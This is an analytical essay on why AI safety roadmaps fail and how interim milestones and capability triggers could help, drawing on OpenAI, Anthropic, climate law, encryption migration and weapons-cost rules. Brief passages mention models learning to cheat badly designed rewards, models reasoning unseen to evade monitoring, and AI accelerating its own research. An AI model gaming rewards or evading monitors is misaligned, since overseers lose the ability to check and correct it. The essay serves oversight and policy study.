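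OpenAI described the change as a reorganisation that would integrate the group more deeply across its research, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). Google and Meta had also broken up or scattered safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), and all three companies argued that safety work belongs throughout an organisation rather than in a separate team. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources for safety work and give it a say in decisions. The Superalignment team was a dedicated team but got neither, so its history does not settle the argument.

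Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also answered Leike in a statement, published in full in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. They wrote that nobody has a proven playbook for reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that a developer can't imagine every future scenario, so it needs rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. They were willing to delay releases until models met the company's safety bar. Their argument resembles the general case for leaving work until later. The strategy is defensible, but they did not mention the 2027 goal.

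Five US senators wrote to Altman that summer. The Office of Senator Brian Schatz asked what steps OpenAI was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if it was not, what percentage it did dedicate. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported OpenAI's reply that it would keep its promise over multiple years. Altman then posted that the 20% was for safety efforts "across the entire company", as quoted by NDTV.

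The 2023 announcement did say that many teams would contribute, so OpenAI had a point. But the announcement promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence and described the safety of current products as separate, existing work. Leike had estimated that more than a hundred people across other teams were already working to make OpenAI's products behave well. If their work counts, the company could reach 20% without doing any research on superintelligence.

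Many of the people who might have continued that research left. By August 2024, they included the co-founder John Schulman and Collin Burns, who had led the team's work on how models generalise from tasks people can check to tasks they can't (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI later disbanded its AGI readiness team as well. Tech Brew, summarising the New Yorker's findings in April 2026, wrote that the company had closed most of its safety teams. Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". The other replacement was testing each new model under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its frontier safety policy. Such testing can reveal that a model is dangerous, but it was not designed to solve superintelligence alignment by 2027.

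### Would milestones have saved the plan?

Leike's milestones could not have helped, because the earliest was due in mid-2025, 14 months after the team closed. A milestone for computing power would have come due much sooner. If OpenAI had promised the team 5% of its July 2023 supply each year, in equal quarterly amounts, and had published what the team received, outsiders would have seen a shortfall before the end of 2023. The senators instead asked their question two months after the team closed.

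A report would have told people inside the company little they did not already know. The researchers knew they had no chips, and the executives who would have read it were the ones turning down the requests. Publishing the figure would have helped mainly by involving people with less to gain from the refusals, such as the board, other staff and legislators. OpenAI would then have had to provide the computing power, explain the delay or admit that it had promised too much.

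If Murati really thought the pledge had never been realistic, the likely result was a smaller pledge. That would still have been an improvement, because the team could have planned around the chips it was going to get, and its members could have decided earlier whether to stay. Leike told the New Yorker that the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

The plan failed too early to test the research idea behind it, so nobody knows whether a fully resourced team would have met the four-year goal.

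### Anthropic's higher safety levels

Anthropic's policy of September 2023 sorted safeguards into tiers called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which are different from RAND's similarly named security levels. If a model passed a certain level of ability, the company had to apply the matching tier before continuing. The policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail. Anthropic writes that it deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. But it promised in the policy to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3.

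According to Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, staff generally took the higher tiers to mean protecting model weights from state-backed attackers, and perhaps also making models resist those attackers' jailbreaks. These safeguards would be required once a model crossed either of two thresholds, one for help with weapons of mass destruction and the other for automating AI research. By early 2026, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability of crossing them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then unless the company paused development, possibly for years, or did something just as drastic, such as releasing models only in very limited settings.

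Anthropic knew in 2023 that one company might be unable to build defences against states. It hoped that by the time models became that capable, the world would see the danger and governments would help, but they did not. The company blames both a political climate that favoured competitiveness and growth and the weakness of its own evidence. Once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are released before they end.

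In version 3.0 of the policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic split the old requirements into two groups. It kept a list of safeguards that it intends to build regardless of what its competitors do, and turned the more ambitious ones into recommendations for the whole industry. In its own plan, it replaced the higher levels with a public roadmap of non-binding goals. Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

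### Karnofsky's account and the critics' reading

Karnofsky blames the loss of urgency over ASL-4 on goals that were daunting and abstract. He says staff could pursue approaches that were unlikely to work, which might produce extremely strong protection but would probably waste a lot of effort, or they could improve security in small steps and hope the requirement would not apply soon. He felt pressure to find that models had not crossed the line, and Anthropic also had a strong motive to declare the safeguards on track.

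Even ASL-3, which the policy did define, confused employees. Some thought its security standard meant that a skilled colleague with authorised access to the weights should be unable to steal them. Others thought the standard didn't cover sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky considers the stricter reading unrealistic in the time available and the looser one not very ambitious. If staff could disagree that much about a tier with a written definition, they had little chance of building towards one the policy barely defined.

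Critics have a simpler explanation, that Anthropic made a promise when it was easy to keep and dropped it when it began to restrict the company. The timing supports them, because the company changed the rule when its leaders thought they might soon have to obey it, and Anthropic says that some models had already clearly approached the policy's thresholds. Critics also ask why Anthropic did not keep the old rule until it was needed. METR's original proposal for such policies, which Karnofsky helped to develop, let a company continue if its competitors were rushing ahead, but the company was then supposed to say openly that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic avoided having to say this by rewriting the policy first.

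Karnofsky replies that he began pushing for the change in February 2025, three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3, and that the old rules were distorting the company's work every day. He concedes that waiting would not have been obviously wrong. But he expects that the announcement would have alarmed nobody and would have taught other developers that they could drop such promises as soon as they became inconvenient. The new policy does require Anthropic to publicly report its reasons if it goes ahead with a high-risk system.

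Karnofsky defends the withdrawal but also concedes that he does not believe any frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. If he is right, the old promise was never worth as much as it seemed, and he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was firm. The critics are right that the company withdrew as it became clear what the promise would require. They have more difficulty showing that keeping it would have produced the security, because Anthropic had no way to build that security in time.

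The worse decision came in 2023, when Karnofsky supported the goal of protecting weights against states even though, he says, he already thought it was out of reach if transformative AI came very soon. He supported it partly because he expected companies to object to anything they could not do, and partly because he hoped people would eventually figure something out. Anthropic could have reviewed the target's feasibility and revised it in 2024, when RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve its top security level. The company would still have had to lower the target, but well before the thresholds were close, when critics would have had less reason to suspect its motives.

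### Three causes of failure

The two cases had three separate causes: OpenAI withheld resources it had promised, Anthropic set a target it could never have achieved alone, and both companies left important parts of their targets unspecified.

| Cause | Early sign | Milestone that could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Resources withheld | The team's first quarterly budgets fall short | A stated amount of computing power each quarter |
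| Target never achievable alone | Experts say that companies will need a government's help | A signed agreement for that help, by a set date |
| Target never specified | Staff disagree about what would count as success | A written test of success, by a set date |

Withheld resources are the easiest problem to detect. The company controls the supply and has the records, so a milestone can reveal the problem within one budget period. But the milestone has to set an amount for each period, and OpenAI pledged only a total for the four years.

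Ordinary progress milestones are a poor test of a target that an organisation cannot achieve alone, because it can meet every milestone that depends on its own work and still miss the target. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, but that was almost no evidence of whether it could keep out state attackers. A company can make no progress alone on a step that only a government can take, so a plan that needs such a step has no slack from the first day. A milestone can reveal this only if it covers the outside help. Even then, a miss is open to interpretation. Anthropic expected governments to act once the danger was plain, so it could have explained the lack of an agreement in 2024 by saying that the danger was not plain yet. With such a milestone, it would at least have had to ask what it would do if the help never came.

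A milestone cannot measure progress towards a target that nobody has specified. People usually discover that a target is unspecified when they try to write a milestone for it. If Anthropic's staff had designed an attack test for ASL-3, they would have had to decide whether the attackers could include a colleague with authorised access.

In 2023, Anthropic had good reasons to leave a distant target vague, so its promise to define ASL-4 when it reached ASL-3 was a sensible milestone. The company kept that promise only in part. It named abilities that would call for stronger safeguards, but nine months after activating ASL-3 it still described the higher levels as largely undefined.

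Vague targets also make the other two problems harder to see. A full description of ASL-4 security would have included measures that no company could provide by itself, and with a quarterly schedule for the 20%, it would have been clear at once that OpenAI was not supplying it. A board reviewing a long plan should therefore ask for the written test of success before it looks at any progress report.

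## Evidence on interim deadlines from experiments and public programmes

Most AI safety roadmaps are too new to show whether interim deadlines work, so the best evidence comes from other fields. Researchers have tested deadlines on students, and governments have used dated targets in climate law, encryption and weapons procurement.

### The deadline experiments

For more than 20 years, the standard evidence for interim deadlines was a 2002 paper by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*. In its first main study, 99 professionals on an MIT executive course had to write three short papers. One section had a paper due every four weeks, while students in the other chose their own deadlines at the start of the course. In both sections, papers lost 1% for each day they were late. The section with evenly spaced deadlines reportedly had an average final grade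 of 88.8, compared with 85.8 for the other.

In the second study, 60 students had three weeks to proofread three documents, each containing 100 errors. They earned 10 cents per correction and lost a dollar for each day late. The 20 students with one document due each week reportedly made 136 corrections on average, and the 20 with a single deadline on the last day made 71. The remaining 20, who set their own deadlines, averaged somewhere in between.

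These results are no longer usable. The journal retracted the paper on 2 September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who investigate suspicious data, had just published their analysis of the original files. Their first post, *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026), reports that 18 of the 20 students with a last-day deadline in the proofreading study had exactly the same scores as another student on all three documents. Their second, *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (2026), presents evidence that somebody changed 13 final grades in the MIT study after the journal's reviewers asked for an extra analysis. Wertenbroch, who says he never had the data, found the evidence of tampering convincing and asked for the retraction. In *An Update* (2026), Ariely acknowledged serious anomalies but wrote that he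 could not explain them from his records or memory.

The proofreading result also failed to replicate. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, randomly assigned 124 students to the same three kinds of deadline, with doubled pay and penalties. The type of deadline had no detectable effect on corrections, lateness or earnings. Interim deadlines got people to finish tasks earlier, but not to do them better. A nearly identical run with 120 students the year before had the same result. The sample was large enough to detect effects as big as those in the 2002 paper, but the study could have missed a modest benefit.

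Two other experiments used stricter deadlines. In one, described in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, Bisin and Hyndman (2020) gave students two weeks to alphabetise three long lists of words, at $15 a list. A list with any mistake earned nothing, and students could not submit lists late. Interim deadlines did not raise the completion rate. Many students started close to the deadline, made a mistake and ran out of time to correct it. Those who gave up on one list usually abandoned the rest.

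Burger, Charness and Lynham (2010), in *Field and Online Experiments on Procrastination and Willpower*, offered students $95 for 75 hours of study in a monitored library room over five weeks. Half also had to keep up with a quota of 12 hours a week or lose the whole payment. Only 15 of the 38 students with quotas finished, compared with 22 of the 36 without. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Part of the gap came from students who never started, nine with quotas and two without.

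The researchers then checked how the free group would have done under the quotas. Only 14 of its 36 members would have qualified, although 22 finished. The other eight finishers had fallen behind at some point and caught up, but the quota rule would have ended the experiment for them. This is probably the most useful result for anyone writing a safety roadmap, because it shows that treating a missed milestone as final can exclude people who would have caught up. If a miss leads to a review instead, they still have a chance to do so.

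The experiments otherwise apply poorly to AI safety plans. They tested whether deadlines make individuals work on small, separate tasks, and nobody used the interim results to change a plan. Holden Karnofsky credits a public goal with speeding up Anthropic's work on jailbreaks. Experiments in which students proofread texts can't confirm or refute his account, because it describes how a company settled competing priorities among its departments.

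In the replication, about nine in ten of the students who could set binding deadlines for themselves did so, but the deadlines did not improve their results. Wertenbroch points out that other research has also found this demand for commitment. Enthusiasm for milestones, including a company's, is therefore weak evidence that they help.

### The UK's carbon budgets

Since the Climate Change Act of 2008, the UK has set long-term milestones called carbon budgets, each of which caps the country's total emissions over five years. The end target is net zero emissions by 2050. Governments have to legislate for each budget long in advance. The seventh covers 2038 to 2042, and Business News Wales' *Fairness Must Drive Seventh Carbon Budget Plans, MPs Tell Government* gives 30 June 2026 as the legal deadline for setting it, eleven and a half years before it starts.

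The Act also provides for a yearly checkpoint. The Climate Change Committee, an independent statutory body, reports to Parliament on progress, and the government must reply. Ministers can reject the committee's advice but can't stop it from publishing its assessment.

The UK met its first three carbon budgets, which ran from 2008 to 2022. Emissions were about 1% below the first cap, 14% below the second and 15% below the third. Some of this was luck, since a recession cut emissions during the first period and the pandemic cut them during the third. The closure of coal power stations had a larger and more lasting effect. The UK is also on track to meet the fourth and fifth budgets, which run to 2032, according to Zemo's *Climate Change Committee urges faster electrification in latest progress report* (2026).

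This record is less reassuring than it looks, because the fourth and fifth budgets were set for a weaker end target. Parliament set them in 2011 and 2016, when the target was an 80% cut by 2050, and did not change them when it raised the target to net zero in 2019. The fifth budget requires emissions to average about 57% below 1990 levels from 2028 to 2032, whereas the UK's pledge under the Paris Agreement is a cut of at least 68% by 2030. The UK can therefore be on track to meet the budget but off track for the pledge. An AI developer could have the same problem if it made its end target more ambitious, or brought it forward, but kept measuring success against the old milestones.

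The committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) deals with this partly by rating plans as well as results. The committee judged that credible or low-risk plans cover only 58% of the cuts needed for 2030, according to the civil engineers' professional body, ICE (2026). Another 17% has no plan at all, a gap Carbon Brief (2026) also noted, and the remaining quarter depends on plans the committee rates as riskier. Someone looking only at emissions, which fell by 1.8% in 2025, would not see these problems until much closer to 2030.

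The sixth budget, for 2033 to 2037, is more clearly back-loaded. ICE notes that it depends on a rapid expansion of engineered removals, meaning machines and processes that take carbon out of the air. It also notes that there is little detail about which technologies will be used, who will pay for them or what happens if they fail. This is much like a safety plan that relies on a research method nobody has yet made to work.

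The UK's Climate Change Act requires the government to have policies that will enable the country to meet its carbon budgets, so campaigners could challenge inadequate plans in court before any budget was missed. In 2022 the High Court ruled the government's net zero strategy unlawful, partly because officials had not shown the minister how much each policy would contribute. In 2024 it struck down the replacement because the minister had approved it on the assumption that every policy would deliver in full. The government had to write a third plan, which it published in autumn 2025.

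Milestones set in law are still subject to politics. Holder's *'A decisive moment'* reports that MPs approved the seventh carbon budget in June 2026 over Conservative and Reform opposition. Beament's *Government commits to 87% cut in UK's climate emissions by 2040* says both parties promise to drop net zero policies. A later Parliament can repeal the Climate Change Act, but it would have to do so in public, and a company can change its roadmap much more easily.

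The main difficulty in copying this system for AI safety is that security and alignment have no agreed measure comparable to tonnes of greenhouse gases. But an outside body could still rate a developer's plans for each goal as credible, risky or missing, years before the final result is known.

### Germany's missing years

German law had the opposite gap, with detailed targets up to 2030 and very little after that. The Climate Protection Act of 2019 required a 55% cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2030 and set a yearly emissions allowance for each sector of the economy until then. For later years, it only required the government to set further allowances in 2025.

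A group of mostly young people challenged the Act, and the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on 24 March 2021. The judges treated emissions as a limited stock. The government's environmental advisers had estimated that Germany could emit about 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards and still do its share to hold warming to 1.75°C. The allowances up to 2030 would have left less than a billion tonnes of that for all later years, or roughly two years' worth at the 2030 rate.

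The court reasoned that the constitution obliges Germany to become climate neutral, so whatever people emit before 2030 reduces what they may emit afterwards. Because almost everything people do causes some emissions, a sudden stop after 2030 would restrict nearly every kind of freedom. The legislature therefore had to spread the burden over time. The judges accepted that the 2030 target, taken alone, was within the legislature's discretion. They ruled the Act unconstitutional because it lacked adequate rules for the years from 2031, and gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to write them. They also objected that a single decision in 2025 might not look far enough ahead for people and companies to prepare.

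The legislature amended the Act within months. It raised the emissions cut for 2030 from 55% to 65%, added a cut of 88% by 2040 with yearly targets for the 2030s, and moved climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045. The court had not ordered a stricter target for 2030, but its reasoning supported one, because setting out the cuts needed in the 2030s shows how much the 2020s leave undone. An approaching election and a tighter EU target probably contributed too.

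Legislators then weakened the yearly checks. Under the original Act, the ministry responsible for a sector had to produce an emergency programme whenever the sector exceeded its allowance, as transport did several years running. Since 2024 the government has had to act only if projections in two consecutive years show the whole economy exceeding its total emissions allowance up to 2030. Supporters can say that this bases action on expected emissions instead of last year's, and lets quick progress in one sector make up for slow progress in another. Critics reply that no single minister now has to answer for a failing sector. Both points are sound, and a company faces the same choice when it decides whether fast work on model testing may offset slow work on security. Sectors can offset one another because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, but a company usually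 shouldn't allow such offsetting, because better testing does nothing to stop a thief from copying the model's weights.

The court's stock of emissions resembles slack, because later effort can't replace what the early years use up. AI developers have no constitutional duty to spread the burden, but their boards can apply the same test. For any roadmap with detailed goals for next year and one large goal at the end, boards can ask staff to write out what would have to be achieved in each year in between.

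### An end date that moved

In the climate cases, the end date either stayed the same or moved by a few years with plenty of notice. Encryption is a closer parallel to AI because AI systems made the original schedule look too slow.

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. Post-quantum cryptography replaces them with problems that neither should be able to solve. The change takes years because vulnerable encryption is built into web servers, bank cards, industrial equipment and much forgotten software. It is urgent even before such a quantum computer exists, because a spy can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them later.

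In 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published three milestones for replacing encryption that quantum computers could break. By 2028, organisations should have found where they use vulnerable encryption and written an initial plan. By 2031 they should have moved their highest-priority systems, and by 2035 everything else. US dates were similar. A 2022 White House memorandum set a goal of removing as much of the quantum risk as feasible by 2035. In 2024 the standards agency NIST proposed discouraging the most common vulnerable methods after 2030 and disallowing them after 2035. The National Security Agency wanted new equipment for national-security systems to support quantum-resistant encryption from January 2027.

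On 2 December 2026 the agency urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. Both companies brought forward their switch to those standards to the first half of 2027, eight years ahead of the general deadline.

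For an organisation that now wants to finish in 2027, the old milestones vary a lot in value.

| Milestone | Original date | Value if the end date moves to 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards agency publishes the new algorithms | August 2024 (met) | Essential, because engineers need agreed methods to install |
| New US national-security equipment supports them | January 2027 | High for equipment bought early, none for older equipment |
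| Organisations find their vulnerable encryption and write a plan | 2028 | High for those that have already done it |
| Organisations move their highest-priority systems | 2031 | The order of priority still helps, but the date is far too late |
| Organisations finish the move | 2035 | None |

The milestones that keep their value produced something people can use at any pace: a standard, a list of systems, or equipment that can run the new methods. The later dates mainly divided up the available time, so they lost their purpose when that time shrank. The UK schedule also allowed organisations to leave their search for vulnerable encryption until 2027, and any that did would now have to search for it and replace it at the same time. The cyber security agency had advised organisations to begin early, but a final date for the search gave them little reason to hurry.

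Some parts of the move were well ahead of the official dates. Browser makers and large network companies had switched on post-quantum protection for many web connections by 2025, because they could do it through software updates. Digital certificates and specialised hardware take longer, since many organisations have to change them together. A developer trying to meet the 2027 date will probably have more difficulty with its suppliers than with its own software.

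The choice of algorithms was also less certain than the dates suggested. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack, found by one of its models, on certain problems related to those behind the new standards. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack does not break the two main US standards. The group expected the attack to improve but still advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards. Engineers therefore have good reason to build systems that let them replace an algorithm without redesigning everything else. This would help if the deadline moved or the chosen algorithm failed.

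An AI developer could sort its own milestones in this way, by asking which would still be useful if a dangerous capability arrived two years early. A complete list of everywhere it stores model weights would still be useful, and so would a tested procedure for moving them to a more secure site. Finishing half the security programme by some date might not be, depending on which half was finished.

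The comparison is limited because engineers already had a published solution when the schedule for encryption moved, and most of the remaining work was installation. Some of the hardest problems in AI safety have no such solution yet. For those problems, an earlier end date would shorten the research itself, and good preparation could make up for less of the lost time.

### The Nunn-McCurdy rule

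The US Congress has used another kind of checkpoint for major weapons programmes since the early 1980s. A review begins when the cost per unit, such as the price of each aircraft, crosses a set threshold, rather than on a fixed date. The rule is named after its sponsors, Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Dave McCurdy.

Under reforms in 2006 and 2009, a programme committed a significant breach if its unit cost rose 15% above the current baseline or 30% above the original one. The department then had to notify Congress. A critical breach, at 25% above the current baseline or 50% above the original, had heavier consequences. The Defense Secretary had to cancel the programme unless the department certified to Congress that it met five conditions:

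- It was essential to national security.
- No cheaper alternative would do the job.
- The new cost estimate was reasonable.
- The programme mattered more than whatever would lose funding to pay for it.
- Its managers could control further costs.

A surviving programme also lost its previous approval and had to restructure, after an inquiry into the causes of the overrun.

Congress added the comparison with the original baseline in 2006 because the department could otherwise restart the count of cost growth by resetting the baseline. Suppose an aircraft has an original price of $100 million, and managers reset the baseline to $120 million and then to $140 million. A critical breach would come at $175 million if the price were compared only with the latest baseline, but it comes at $150 million when the price is also compared with the original. Companies that revise their safety roadmaps every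 few months could similarly make one long delay look like several short ones, and keeping the first version of each goal visible is an easy way to prevent this.

Breaches have been common, but few have led to cancellation. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, counted 74 breaches between 1997 and early 2011, 39 of them critical. They involved 47 programmes, about a third of all major programmes. The department cancelled only a few programmes after a critical breach, including a Navy missile defence system in 2001, an armed reconnaissance helicopter in 2008 and a new presidential helicopter in 2009. It certified most of the others, among them the F-35 fighter in 2010.

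A recent case was the Sentinel, a nuclear missile meant to replace the Minuteman III. The Air Force reported a critical cost breach in January 2024. That July the Defense Department certified the programme at an estimated $140.9 billion, 81% more than the 2020 estimate, and expected a delay of several years. Much of the increase came from the launch sites and command centres rather than the missile. The department withdrew the programme's approval and ordered a restructuring, but kept the project because it saw no acceptable substitute.

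Critics can fairly call certification a routine waiver, since the department judges its own programmes and nearly always finds them essential. But Congress may have wanted to force a decision rather than achieve a certain number of cancellations. After each critical breach, senior officials must put their reasons in writing, find out what went wrong and produce a new estimate. Some managers may also cut costs to avoid a breach, which would not appear in any count of cancellations. It is hard to tell whether these benefits are worth the effort, because nobody can observe what the same programmes would have cost without the rule.

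A programme can also breach the threshold because it buys fewer units. When the Navy cut its order of Zumwalt destroyers from ten to three, the development costs were spread over fewer ships, and the unit cost rose enough to cause a critical breach in 2010. The following year, Congress created a waiver that excused programmes from seeking a new approval if the breach was mainly due to a change in quantity. Similarly, if a safety threshold were based on the share of a company's models that had passed a test, the company could breach it by retiring several models that had passed.

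The most useful part of the rule for AI developers is that a programme is cancelled by default unless someone justifies continuing it. The certification record suggests that this default becomes weak when the people who certify a programme also want it to survive, and a company that considers its next model essential would probably behave the same way. The rule also applies only to costs. A weapons programme can run years late without a breach if its unit cost stays under the threshold, so a safety roadmap that copied the mechanism would need to apply it to the forecast completion date as well as the budget.

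## Calendar dates and capability triggers

An AI developer can set its checkpoints by date, just as the UK's climate committee reports every year. It can instead use capability triggers, like the Nunn-McCurdy rule, which starts a review only when costs cross a threshold.

Outsiders can easily check whether a company held a review by 30 June. But a fixed date doesn't adjust to how fast AI improves, so a review that seemed early when the company scheduled it may come too late. A review triggered by a capability keeps pace with progress, but only if somebody can measure that capability. The people who measure it often work for the company that a positive result would burden, and they can dispute a test result more easily than a date.

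### How early a trigger has to fire

Suppose a company reviews its models every R months, a safeguard takes L months to build, and the relevant ability doubles every d months. In the worst case, the company's best model falls just short of the trigger at one review and passes it the next day. Nobody notices for R months, and the company then needs another L months to build the safeguard. Over that time ability doubles (R + L)/d times. For the safeguard to be ready when ability becomes dangerous, the trigger must sit below the danger level by a factor of

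2^((R + L)/d)

The safety margin has to cover growth in capability both between reviews and while the safeguard is being built. If capability doubles every six months, a company that reviews its models every six months and needs six months to build the safeguard has to allow for two doublings, a factor of 4. A company that reviews twice as often, every three months, but needs a year to build the safeguard has to allow for two and a half doublings, a factor of about 5.7.

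Both examples assume slower progress than researchers have recently measured. METR tracks the length of task that AI can complete half the time, judged by how long the task takes a human professional. This length used to double about every seven months, but the forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months for models released in 2025. The last column of this table applies that pace to a hypothetical danger level, completing a task that takes a person 160 hours, or about a month of work.

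| Reviews every | Safeguard takes | Factor if d = 6 months | Factor if d = 3.5 months | Trigger for a 160-hour danger level (d = 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 4 | 11 | 15-hour tasks |
| 3 months | 12 months | 5.7 | 20 | 8-hour tasks |
| 1 month | 12 months | 4.5 | 13 | 12-hour tasks |
| 3 months | 24 months | 23 | 210 | 46-minute tasks |

More frequent reviews cannot make up for a long lead time because they shorten only the review interval, R. If a safeguard takes a year to put in place and the doubling time is 3.5 months, even a company that tested its models continuously would need a factor of 11. Cutting a month from the lead time helps as much as cutting a month from the review interval, but a company with quarterly reviews can cut at most three months from the interval, while its lead time is twelve months. It can shorten the lead time by building the slow parts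 in advance, as the SL5 task force advises.

Triggers stop being useful in the bottom row. The best models could already do 46-minute tasks in early 2025, so a trigger for a two-year building project would have fired long ago. A company should start such projects on a set date, preferably now, and use triggers only for safeguards it can finish in months.

The formula also assumes a constant doubling time. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index, and reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, speeding up in April 2024. Suppose a company sets its trigger a factor of 4 below the danger level, expecting that margin to last 12 months. If progress then doubles in speed, the margin lasts only six months, the whole interval between reviews. In the worst case, the company doesn't discover that a model has passed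 the trigger until the day the model becomes dangerous, and it hasn't started on the safeguard. It would have needed a factor of 16 to be safe at the new pace.

The margin needs to be wider for two other reasons. Tests can understate what a model can do, and if they might miss half of its ability, the company has to double the factor. Ability also tends to jump when a new model finishes training, so it could go from below the trigger to above the danger level without any review in between.

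### What a trigger should measure

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required the company to reassess its models whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or sooner if enough months had passed, and to keep a sixfold buffer below the danger threshold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so tripling both increases it ninefold.

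Under the formula, the fourfold growth between reviews used up most of that buffer and left a factor of 1.5 for building safeguards. Steady growth would use up the remainder in a little under a third of the interval between reviews. A company might adjust a software filter in that time, but it could not rebuild a data centre.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024, saying the science of evaluations was too immature for it to specify how large a buffer should be. It also replaced its prespecified tests with a requirement that staff show a model to be far enough from each threshold. It argued, correctly, that tests chosen in advance can miss new risks or be too cautious. The new rule also puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, but it leaves them to argue about what counts as far enough. If Anthropic didn't know how large the buffer should be, it had a better reason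 to widen it than to remove the number.

Training compute alone is easier to count, and California's law uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. But Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, wrote that many recent gains came from better algorithms rather than more computing power. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. This would cover more of today's models but would also become outdated as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, developers could make up for the tenfold cut in about two years.

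Kaplan was answering a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to base limits on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Pachocki suggested that each developer commit to a series of limits based on loss and other measures, and not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. Loss has an advantage over compute as a measure because it also reflects improvements in algorithms.

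Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. He compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, and IT之家 gives his figures for four OpenAI models.

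| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the number, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that companies split text into pieces differently and train on different data, so their losses are hard to compare.

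Loss may still contain information that a capability score lacks. Kaplan concedes that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. He would therefore combine several measures: capability scores after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up research. Letting any one of these trigger a review would lead to some unnecessary reviews, but a developer could not avoid every review by manipulating one number. Better tests will also remain necessary. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

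### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

A model that speeds up AI research shortens the doubling time that every other margin depends on. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, sets a threshold for such models, with two alternative tests. A model passes the first if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

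The second test is whether AI has dramatically accelerated progress. It is met only if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, compared with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, in a way that makes further acceleration likely. The policy defines a doubled rate as two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective compute, a year at the doubled rate would bring an 81-fold increase.

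Measuring a rate of progress takes time. Suppose a company's pace doubles overnight and its analysts measure progress over the previous 12 months. After six months they see an increase of 50%. They see the full doubling only after a year, when the company has already made two years' worth of progress at the old pace. A six-month window would show the doubling in half the time but would include fewer models. Anthropic can act sooner because its policy also covers a doubling that the company expects, but then the trigger depends on a forecast.

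Events in 2026 suggest that even well-informed people can't agree on when the company crosses this threshold. Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview key staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capability scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports these figures. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had played a large role in late 2025.

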